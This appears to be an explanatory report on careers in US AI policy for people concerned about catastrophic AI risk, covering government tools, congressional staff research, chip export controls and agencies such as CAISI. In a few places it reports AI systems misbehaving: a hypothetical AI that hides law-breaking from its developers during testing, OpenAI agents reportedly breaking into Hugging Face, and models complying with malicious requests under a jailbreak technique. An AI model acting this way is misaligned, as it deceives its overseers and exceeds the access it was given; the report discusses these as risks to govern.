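# Careers in AI policy for people concerned with existential risk

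## What the work is and what it hopes to prevent

AI policy is the work of deciding what governments do about artificial intelligence and carrying out those decisions. People in the field write bills and briefing papers, test AI models for governments, argue over the wording of rules, or lobby from outside government. Some are worried about jobs or copyright, others about biased software or military competition with China. This report is about a smaller group who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who work in or around government to make that less likely.

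An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers very large-scale harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fall under American jurisdiction, as do key parts of the supply chain for the chips they use. This is the main reason *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the federal government as probably the most consequential regulator of AI in the world.

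### The catastrophes at issue

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways nobody can correct or stop. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage gave the example of an AI system with the goal of making money, which might break the law to do so without its developers seeing any sign of this during testing. With a far more capable system and a badly specified goal, the same kind of surprise could do damage worldwide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the report that this outcome remains hypothesised. Smaller incidents have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves)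 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes as a loss-of-control incident. Informed people disagree enormously in their forecasts of whether such failures could grow into extinction.

Catastrophic misuse needs only a capable model and a person with bad intentions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". The usual example is a biological weapon. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic has since reported shutting down several efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have contributed to such weapons.

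War and extreme concentration of power are harder to picture, because the AI may work exactly as its owners intend. Two states that believe they are in a race, even mistakenly, may take risks they would otherwise avoid. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) compares this to the nuclear arms race. A government with a large lead in AI could also use it for surveillance and repression so extensive that its opponents could not recover. Amodei worries about China in this respect and then, with some embarrassment, about AI companies, which own the data centres, understand the models best and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people a day.

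### Why companies might not prevent them unaided

Companies that build frontier AI have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, but the case for government involvement is that competition can weaken those reasons. If the rewards go to whoever gets ahead, each developer is tempted to move effort from safety research to making its models more capable, which 80,000 Hours calls a race to the bottom.

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Either can take the lead by racing if its rival slows down. A company that slows down while its rival races loses its market and removes little of the danger. Racing looks better to each company whatever the other does, so both race, though neither wanted that outcome. In principle, an outside authority can solve this by requiring both to slow down.

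By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were making this argument themselves. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. In June Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the reasoning about competition, because 80,000 Hours had published much the same reasoning in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

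Two other difficulties are more fundamental. First, an authority solves the dilemma only if it can bind everyone in the race, and the US government cannot bind China. CBS News reports that the White House has pressed ahead with advanced AI largely because it believes the United States must outpace China, which is the same dilemma between countries. Second, a government strong enough to stop a company can abuse that strength. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that vague powers over AI would let this administration or a later one punish a company for models it considers "too woke" or biased. This objection should also concern people who count extreme concentration of power among the catastrophes they want to prevent.

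### What a government can do

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises readers to start with the danger they fear most, then choose a policy tool to address it. Someone worried about misuse might work on making companies liable for serious harm, someone worried about conflict might work on international agreements, and someone worried about AI takeover might work on safety tests before release. The main tools are already in use somewhere, at least in a weak form.

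A government can test models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. More worryingly, even when a model identified a question as having a dangerous use, it usually answered. DualChem's developers keep the questions secret because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability being tested.

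AI policy can require disclosure. For example, California's 2025 law SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A client briefing from the law firm Pillsbury notes that New York has also legislated on frontier models, and describes a draft federal bill that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

A government can license releases of AI models or block them. Under licensing, a developer would need permission before releasing a model, roughly as a drug maker does before selling a medicine. Some officials in the Trump administration had publicly likened their plans to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported. President Trump then ruled this out in an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order invites developers to give the government access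 to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the administration blocked two models anyway. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow way around the model's safeguards. It also wrote that a government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. Bove (2026) reports in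 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration relaxed the controls at the end of June, and that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities examine future frontier models before release. The United States has thus shown that it can quickly take a frontier model off the market, using a power meant for exports and without published criteria for when to use it.

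Chip export controls act earlier, before a model is trained. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that decides who may buy them has some influence over who can build one. In his first term, President Trump mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei. President Biden extended the controls to whole categories of advanced chips, and Trump rolled back these broader controls in 2025.

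Governments also fund research. According to 80,000 Hours, federal departments spent $69 million on national AI research institutes in 2024, compared with about $11 billion on autonomous military applications.

Governments can also negotiate with other states. The governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The report isn't binding, but it gives governments a shared account of the evidence, which they would need before agreeing on anything stronger.

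### How American policy is made

Members of Congress introduce bills, but their aides do most of the writing. Committee staff, who specialise in their committee's subjects, write more of the text than personal staff, who work for one member on many subjects. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Few bills pass on their own, so drafters often attach their text to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

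An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. White House staff usually draft it, often with the agencies concerned. It can take effect the day the president signs it, but it cannot override a law, and the next president can revoke it.

Agency rules fill in the details of laws. Congress grants the authority, and career civil servants, who stay when administrations change, write the rules under political appointees, who leave with the administration that chose them. For example, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security specifies which chips need permission to be exported and where they may go.

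Officials decide much of a policy's substance after it is signed. Trump's June order gave them 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early access. It left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered". The officials finished by the beginning of August, CBS News reports, and the White House then kept the framework confidential. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. 80,000 Hours has such choices in mind when it argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas.

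### Where the career path came from

Many of the first people to work on AI risk in policy, and many of their funders, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. 80,000 Hours, which is part of that movement, published Brundage's guide in 2017, and Wiblin (2017) publicised it in a podcast episode, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. Brundage guessed that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. 80,000 Hours followed in 2019 with an article on American policy careers, saw room for "hundreds of people", and hired a specialist to advise them.

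The same year, Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, which is an organisation that researches policy and tries to get its ideas used but has no legal power of its own. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the launch funding, $55 million over five years, under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and critics dispute what its money has bought. CSET later grew to more than 50 full-time staff.

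The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government and think tanks, had its first fellows in 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and interest in regulating AI rose sharply. A year later Britain and the United States announced institutes to test frontier models. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and had changed its initials to CAISSI by October 2026.

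## The argument for a policy career, premise by premise

Someone who takes a job in AI policy to make a catastrophe less likely is relying on five claims:

1. Governments will make decisions that raise or lower the risk.
2. People below the top shape those decisions.
3. This person would act differently from whoever else would hold the job.
4. The difference would reduce the risk.
5. It would come in time.

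The argument depends on all of these premises. An aide who rewrites half a law has done nothing to reduce catastrophic risk if the law doesn't address the danger, or if the next candidate for the job would have written the same words.

### Whether government decisions change the risk

Governments can clearly act on frontier AI. The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 relied on powers that existed well before either model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces these powers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. In January 2025, the Biden administration used them to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, but the powers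 remained in law, and officials used them a year later to issue the directive by letter.

It is less clear whether such decisions change the level of risk. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws against it in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mainly dealt with prescriptions, while the rise came from illegally made fentanyl. An AI law could fail in the same way if it is written for current models and the danger comes from later ones.

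In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Defenders of policy careers reply that the government had the power it needed but set the threshold badly, which someone who understood chips might have prevented. That seems right, but it makes the first premise conditional. Government decisions reduce risk when their details are good, and that depends a lot on who writes them.

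### Whether people below the top matter

The usual argument for taking junior and mid-level policy jobs is that politicians have no time to become experts, so they defer to people who are. Some political scientists doubt this, at least for Congress, and see aides as extensions of the members who hire them. *Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025) tries to measure which view is right.

Aides' names do not appear on the bills they write, so Kao and Ji looked at what happened when aides changed jobs. They used House payroll records to track where about 15,000 personal aides worked between 2016 and 2022, roughly 2,800 of whom changed offices. If an office starts producing more bills when an aide arrives, and her old office starts producing fewer, she probably accounts for part of the difference. By this method, aides explained 49% of the gap between high-output and low-output offices in bills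 introduced, but only 20 to 25% of the gap in bills that got out of committee or passed the House, and about 40% of the gap in bills that became law. A second analysis followed offices quarter by quarter and put the aides' share of the difference in bills introduced at around 40%. Output changed in the quarter of the move and not before, so productive offices were probably not just hiring people whose output was already rising.

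This is good evidence that aides as a group matter, but weaker evidence that any one aide does. The evidence is also about bills introduced, most of which die in committee, so an aide could get a member to introduce many AI bills without changing the law. Kao and Ji also found that members account for most of the left-right differences in what offices propose, while aides account for about 80% of the differences on less partisan questions. That is encouraging for AI policy as long as AI doesn't become a partisan issue. Chip controls largely haven't so far. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to stop companies from getting around them by renting restricted chips through the cloud.

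An aide's impact also depends heavily on where they work. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*, used House data from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who have the power to use good staff, and to the newest members, who need the help. Gertler argues in *Many AI policy careers won't matter* that some roles are much more promising than others.

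### What aides know and whom they hear from

If members rely on their aides, it matters what influences the aides. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports on a survey emailed to the top policy staff of every House and Senate office in August 2016, which received 101 replies, a response rate of 9.6%. The survey asked each aide to guess what percentage of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies. The paper compares these guesses with estimates of local opinion based on large national surveys.

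The aides guessed poorly, with 91% underestimating public support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimating support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Aides with long careers in Congress guessed no better than newer ones. Aides' own opinions also affected their guesses. Depending on the issue, aides who favoured a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points in how far they misjudged public support.

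The survey also contained two experiments. In one, half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party. They reported how many of the four had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The first half averaged 2.84 and the second 3.30, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from talking to a donor. People admit to more in a list like this than when asked directly, but the method needs large samples, and with about a hundred aides the margin of error includes zero.

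In the other experiment, the aides imagined getting letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought they represented constituents' views at least somewhat, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each percentage is based on only 17 to 36 aides, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the gap between company employees and the other two groups is large.

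Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say they did not measure aides' effect on policy, and AI was not among their five issues. For someone considering AI policy, the study mainly suggests that senior aides know less than they think and rely on whoever contacts them. A well-informed colleague could correct them, but a well-funded lobbyist with the opposite aim could also sway them. AI companies have employees who can write letters, while safety groups mostly rely on members, whose letters did worst in the study. An aide who is frightened of AI should also expect to overestimate how many voters share the fear.

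*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) gives some idea of what personal access is worth. American lobbying firms have to disclose what each client pays and which lobbyists work for it. The study matched these disclosures for 1998 to 2008 with records of who had once worked for whom in Congress, then looked at what happened to a former aide's business when the old boss left office. After a senator retires, the former aide has lost only the connection and still knows as much about policy. The study compared these lobbyists with former aides whose old bosses stayed in office, adjusting separately for each party and chamber.

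Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist in the group, and it was still down about 20% three years later. The drop was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations. Lobbyists whose former senators sat on neither committee had no measurable loss. For former House aides, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found no reliable drop on average, but a 35% drop if the member had sat on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee.

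So clients pay a lot for access to a powerful politician, beyond what they pay for the lobbyist's knowledge. The study has no direct evidence on whether the money gets them the laws they want, and it doesn't measure what aides achieve while still in government. Its narrower lesson for a career is that connections made in a congressional office are valuable, and most valuable near a powerful committee. But companies can buy these connections too, and many lose their value when the boss leaves office.

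### Whether someone else would have done the same

If an applicant turns a job down, the office hires another one. This is the most awkward objection to the whole argument, because it applies even to people who would be very good at the job. Kao and Ji found that aides within an office are highly substitutable, meaning that one aide's extra work can make up for another's shortfall. A single departure therefore does little to the number of bills. (What the bills are about is another matter, and the finding doesn't cover it.)

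People who recommend these careers reply that the replacement would often be worse. According to 80,000 Hours, policy organisations have far more openings for technically skilled people than qualified candidates. Kumar Garg, who advises science donors and used to work in the White House, told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that policy generally has the same problem: "We're always talent-blocked." Both have an interest in attracting people to this work, and neither says how many posts are unfilled. But if they are right, a job on chip controls might otherwise go to a generalist who cannot tell whether a performance threshold makes sense, or to nobody.

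The replacement may also have different priorities. 80,000 Hours warns that most people in government are not prioritising AI safety, so whoever else got the job probably wouldn't either. How much that matters depends on how much discretion the job allows. An aide who keeps pushing a cause the boss dislikes will soon lose the job. Aides have discretion on matters where the boss has no firm view, such as which expert to invite to a hearing or whether a definition in a bill covers models that a company uses only internally.

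The reply is weak when the runner-up comes from the same small group of people worried about existential risk. Someone who narrowly beats another safety-minded candidate to a post makes very little difference to how the job is done, and the main effect may be on what the other candidate does next.

### A rough calculation

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened with whoever else would have held it. For a single decision, it can be written as a product:

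**Counterfactual impact = P × C × D × R**

- **P** is the chance of being in a relevant post when the decision arises. The premise about time comes in here, since someone who arrives after the decision has a P of zero. In Kao and Ji's data the average aide stayed in Congress for just over two years, so P is small for any decision that nobody can date in advance.
- **C** is the chance of changing the decision, given that the person is in post.
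- **D** is the share of that chance which the replacement would not have had. If one person has a 4% chance of changing a decision and the replacement would have had 2%, D is one half.
- **R** is how much the changed decision lowers the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 20%, C is 4% and D is one half. Their product is 0.4%, or one chance in 250 that the career makes any difference to the decision. Suppose also that the better decision lowers the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, so R is 0.001. Multiplying all four numbers gives 0.000004, or four in a million.

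Multiplying that small number by eight billion people gives 32,000 lives in expectation, which is why some people will accept 249 chances in 250 of achieving nothing. But almost any number looks impressive when multiplied by eight billion, which is a reason to be suspicious of the method. Halving each of the four factors cuts the result to a sixteenth, or about 2,000 lives, and nobody knows any of the four to within a factor of two. The calculation is more useful for comparing jobs, or for finding the weakest part of a plan, than for deciding whether policy work as a whole is worthwhile.

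The factors also affect one another. A person may raise P by getting along with everyone and never objecting, but by the time the decision arrives, they may differ very little from the replacement.

R deserves the most attention because it can be negative. Suppose the other invented numbers stay the same, but the changed decision has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. R then falls to a fifth of its earlier value, 0.0002, and the expected benefit falls to 0.8 in a million. If the two chances are reversed, the career adds 0.8 in a million to the risk of extinction. In that case, talent, good contacts and persistence increase the harm because they raise the other three factors.

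### How policy work can backfire

80,000 Hours thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance work, partly because a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank paper. It lists three ways to do harm.

An aide can politicise AI safety, for example by persuading a combative senator to make AI risk a signature issue. The senator's enemies then have a reason to dismiss it that has nothing to do with AI. Kao and Ji's results suggest that aides would also lose some of their own influence, since they matter most on questions that the parties haven't yet taken sides on.

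A policy can also give the false impression that somebody is managing a risk. The 2022 chip threshold could have had this effect on anyone who read the rule but didn't know that Nvidia sold chips that fell below it. A mandatory safety test that measures the wrong thing would be worse, because companies could advertise that they had passed it. A weak law may also use up the political will for a stronger one.

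Finally, policy can suppress technology that would have done a great deal of good, because the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. A model that finds security holes for attackers, for example, also finds them for defenders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than it did in all of 2025. A government that blocks such a model protects people from some attacks but leaves them open to others. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the model, but the trade-off exists regardless.

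It is hard to tell which policies to avoid, even for someone who knows these dangers. For example, people who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether export controls on advanced chips help.

### Chip export controls: buying time or speeding up a race

Supporters of chip controls argue that they buy time. If China can't get enough advanced chips, its models will fall behind. American developers can then delay a release for testing, and American officials can regulate them without fearing that China will take the lead. Anthropic argues that tighter controls, together with action against Chinese copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to impose any. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests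 under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so its claims shouldn't be accepted on its word alone, but it has good evidence about the number of chips. It cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also named the shortage of computing power as a main constraint. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the controls with giving the United States a commanding lead in key respects, but doubts that it will last. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that this gives it a lead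 of one to two years.

The lead in actual models is much smaller than that. In May 2026, after three and a half years of controls, Anthropic itself put it at "at least several months", which it attributes to leaks in the controls. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that chips rented remotely could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. It also cites a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If so, good Chinese models are poor evidence either that chips don't matter or that the controls, as enforced, have delayed China much.

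Some critics who say the controls speed up a race mean that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more resourceful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings article, published after DeepSeek's breakthrough, which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by leading engineers to do more with less. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty in China, and that developers there adapted with more efficient models and with chips that complied with the rules. Anthropic answers that efficiency multiplies computing power rather than replacing it, and that finding efficient methods itself takes many experiments on many chips.

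A related fear is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Washington tested this more or less by accident in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind the best, to approved Chinese customers. Officials seem to have reasoned that sales could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If the controls were driving that push, relaxing them should have weakened it. Instead Beijing restricted H200 imports to favour domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of this generation of products to China in the quarter to late October 2026, but that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that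 it had stopped shipping them.

Beijing may have wanted its own chips all along, as Anthropic argues, since China's big industrial programmes began years before the controls. Or the controls may have convinced Beijing that it could never again depend on American suppliers, in which case they sped up Chinese chipmaking and were relaxed too late to undo the effect. The episode doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the hope that selling more chips now would slow China's own industry very much.

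Other critics worry more about what each government believes the other is doing than about chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief that there is a race spreads. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the American approach risks open conflict and undermines any global framework for AI safety. This is the most serious objection for people who care about extinction, and also the hardest to test. The two governments are still talking, and Trump left to meet Xi Jinping on 16 November 2026, the same day his administration issued a new rule against remote access to chips. But nobody can observe whether they would have reached a safety agreement without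 the controls.

The weakest step in the case for buying time is the last one, from having a lead to using it for safety. A company that is a year ahead can spend the year on testing or try to extend its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes American policy as giving up safety oversight for a short-lived advantage, the opposite of what people who want to buy time intend. Amodei, who supports export controls, wrote in June 2026 that measures such as these and transparency laws "are not enough" and had only seemed to be all that was possible. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more basic point that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

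A Brookings commentary discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that many decisions about chips depend on how soon one expects superintelligence. If it is close, a lead of even a few months could matter enormously, and the growth of a Chinese chip industry by the 2030s hardly matters. If it is far off, such a lead matters little, and the United States may have given up a market and created a rival.

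On the evidence so far, export controls restrict China's supply of chips and would restrict it more with better enforcement, but nobody knows whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, or by how much. The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that the exporter knows will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold and notes that officials will judge applications case by case. Somebody had to choose that threshold, and a person with technical training probably chose it better than a generalist would have. By the first three premises, this is an excellent job. But two people with the same fear of AI could reasonably spend their careers on opposite sides of the policy, one tightening the rule and the other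 trying to repeal it, and one of them would be increasing the risk unless the policy makes no difference.

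## Jobs in the US executive branch: authority and expertise

Officials who write chip export rules at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, have legal authority because companies must obey those rules. A government job can also give someone influence through access, meaning the chance to speak to decision-makers and be believed, or through technical expertise, such as knowing how to tell whether an AI model is dangerous or whether a proposed rule would work.

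A job can have authority, expertise or influence without the others. In July 2026 a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis before Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He replied that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre, S&P Global (2026) reports. CAISI has the expertise, but no company or agency has to act on its findings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon went to him when it was worried about Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

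80,000 Hours similarly distinguishes between an office's formal and informal powers. Anyone can look up the legal powers, but informal influence is hard to see from outside, so 80,000 Hours recommends talking to people who have worked in or near the office.

### The offices and what their staff do

The Executive Office of the President, usually just called the White House, has about 2,000 staff in more than 20 offices. Most of these offices have small budgets and get their way by persuading agencies. Four of them matter a lot for frontier AI:

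- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president and gets agencies to follow a common plan. For example, its staff have brought agencies together on methods for evaluating AI, although they did not control the money.
- The Office of Management and Budget prepares the president's budget request, so its staff can raise or cut an agency's figure before Congress sees it.
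- The National Security Council's staff prepare decisions that involve the military, the intelligence agencies and diplomats all at once.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, coordinates the defence of computer networks.

Lists of the most promising offices to work in go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours left the Office of the National Cyber Director off its list of the five most promising White House offices, but by June 2026 the director, Sean Cairncross, was at the centre of AI policy. He was also in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department he thought had become too involved.

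BIS staff write and enforce export rules and decide on licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. BIS doesn't need those departments' approval to send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Commerce used such a letter against Anthropic. BIS has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, which would pay for many more staff. But its authority matters only when its leaders want to use it. S&P Global cites a think tank's finding that BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A civil servant there could have had an excellent case against a company, and BIS might still not have acted on it.

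The Defense Department includes the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models the June executive order covers. The NSA's technical staff therefore have both expertise and some authority, though companies take part voluntarily. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was also using the AI model Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

Other defence officials buy and deploy AI. The department's Super Intelligence Office, called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026, supports the Maven Smart System and a data platform for the military. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's stated mission is an "SI-First" military. Someone who wants to slow military AI would be working against that mission, but they might still affect how carefully the office tests systems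 before use.

Officials also have power over AI through contracts. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and the control of autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is contesting the label in court. Officials who negotiate such terms help decide what the military can do with frontier AI, even though they aren't usually thought of as AI regulators.

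The Energy Department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and studies how AI could endanger the power grid. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that directed Energy, Defense, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help AI companies secure their data centres. That work would suit someone most worried that a hostile state or criminal group will steal a dangerous model.

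### Political appointees and civil servants

About 4,000 political appointees work in the executive branch, around 225 of them in the White House. They include department heads and many of their advisers, and they can decide questions on which civil servants can only advise. Appointees usually get their jobs through connections to the administration, after political vetting, and the most senior also need Senate confirmation. 80,000 Hours does not consider this a realistic first job for anyone without unusually good connections.

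An appointee may have great influence for a year and none the year after, and even during that year has little control over the agenda. In June 2026, Axios reported that David Sacks, a main architect of Trump's AI policy, had stepped back from daily work, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and that Cairncross was losing his head of policy. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who shared Sacks's and Krishnan's views, took up much of their work.

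Civil servants usually stay when the administration changes. They run the tests and know why earlier efforts failed. They also have to carry out policies they disagree with, including in the White House, where about nine in ten staff are career officials. Most are hired through public job postings, where applications must follow strict formatting rules and the wait can last months. Jobs that involve secret material also require a security clearance, which only US citizens can get and may take more than a year.

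The difference in job security is smaller than it used to be, and some government jobs no longer fit the traditional picture of a civil servant who cannot easily be fired. For example, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has advertised technical jobs there on appointments that it may extend for up to four years. New staff may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The notice lists the agency's needs and interests among the considerations for that decision.

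The same notice shows that federal hiring can be reasonable when an agency is short of people. NIST can hire directly for these posts, without ranking the applicants. Degrees don't count towards the qualifications, and the résumé can be at most two pages. Applicants need experience, including a year of machine-learning or software work at an upper-middle federal grade or the equivalent.

Most junior civil service jobs are less attractive. 80,000 Hours advises people to judge an early job by whom they will meet, what they will learn and how much the credential is worth, and its description of federal agencies suggests that junior posts there often do badly by those standards. Hiring is slow and opaque. Agencies are specialised, follow fixed procedures and tend to avoid risk, so a new official may see only a small piece of one policy. In Congress, by comparison, a strong performer can go from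 intern to an influential policy job in two or three years.

Some people still have good reason to start in an agency. A security clearance makes its holder more competitive for other cleared jobs, and someone who already knows machine learning may gain more from a technical post at CAISI or the NSA than from a general one in Congress. An agency also suits people who mainly want continuity and don't mind waiting for it.

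### CAISI: the best people and a very small budget

CAISI has attracted more interest from people worried about catastrophic AI risk than any other federal office, because its job is close to what they want a government to do. It tests American and foreign models for dangerous abilities, including helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. According to 80,000 Hours, it is also developing tests for loss of control. The June executive order, by contrast, sets up tests only for hacking ability.

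It can access unreleased models only with the companies' consent. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 the government added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI's staff are widely regarded as some of the best technical talent in Washington. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has long supported work on AI risk.) The head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But the centre has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His replacement, Chris Fall,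 resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has done both jobs since then.

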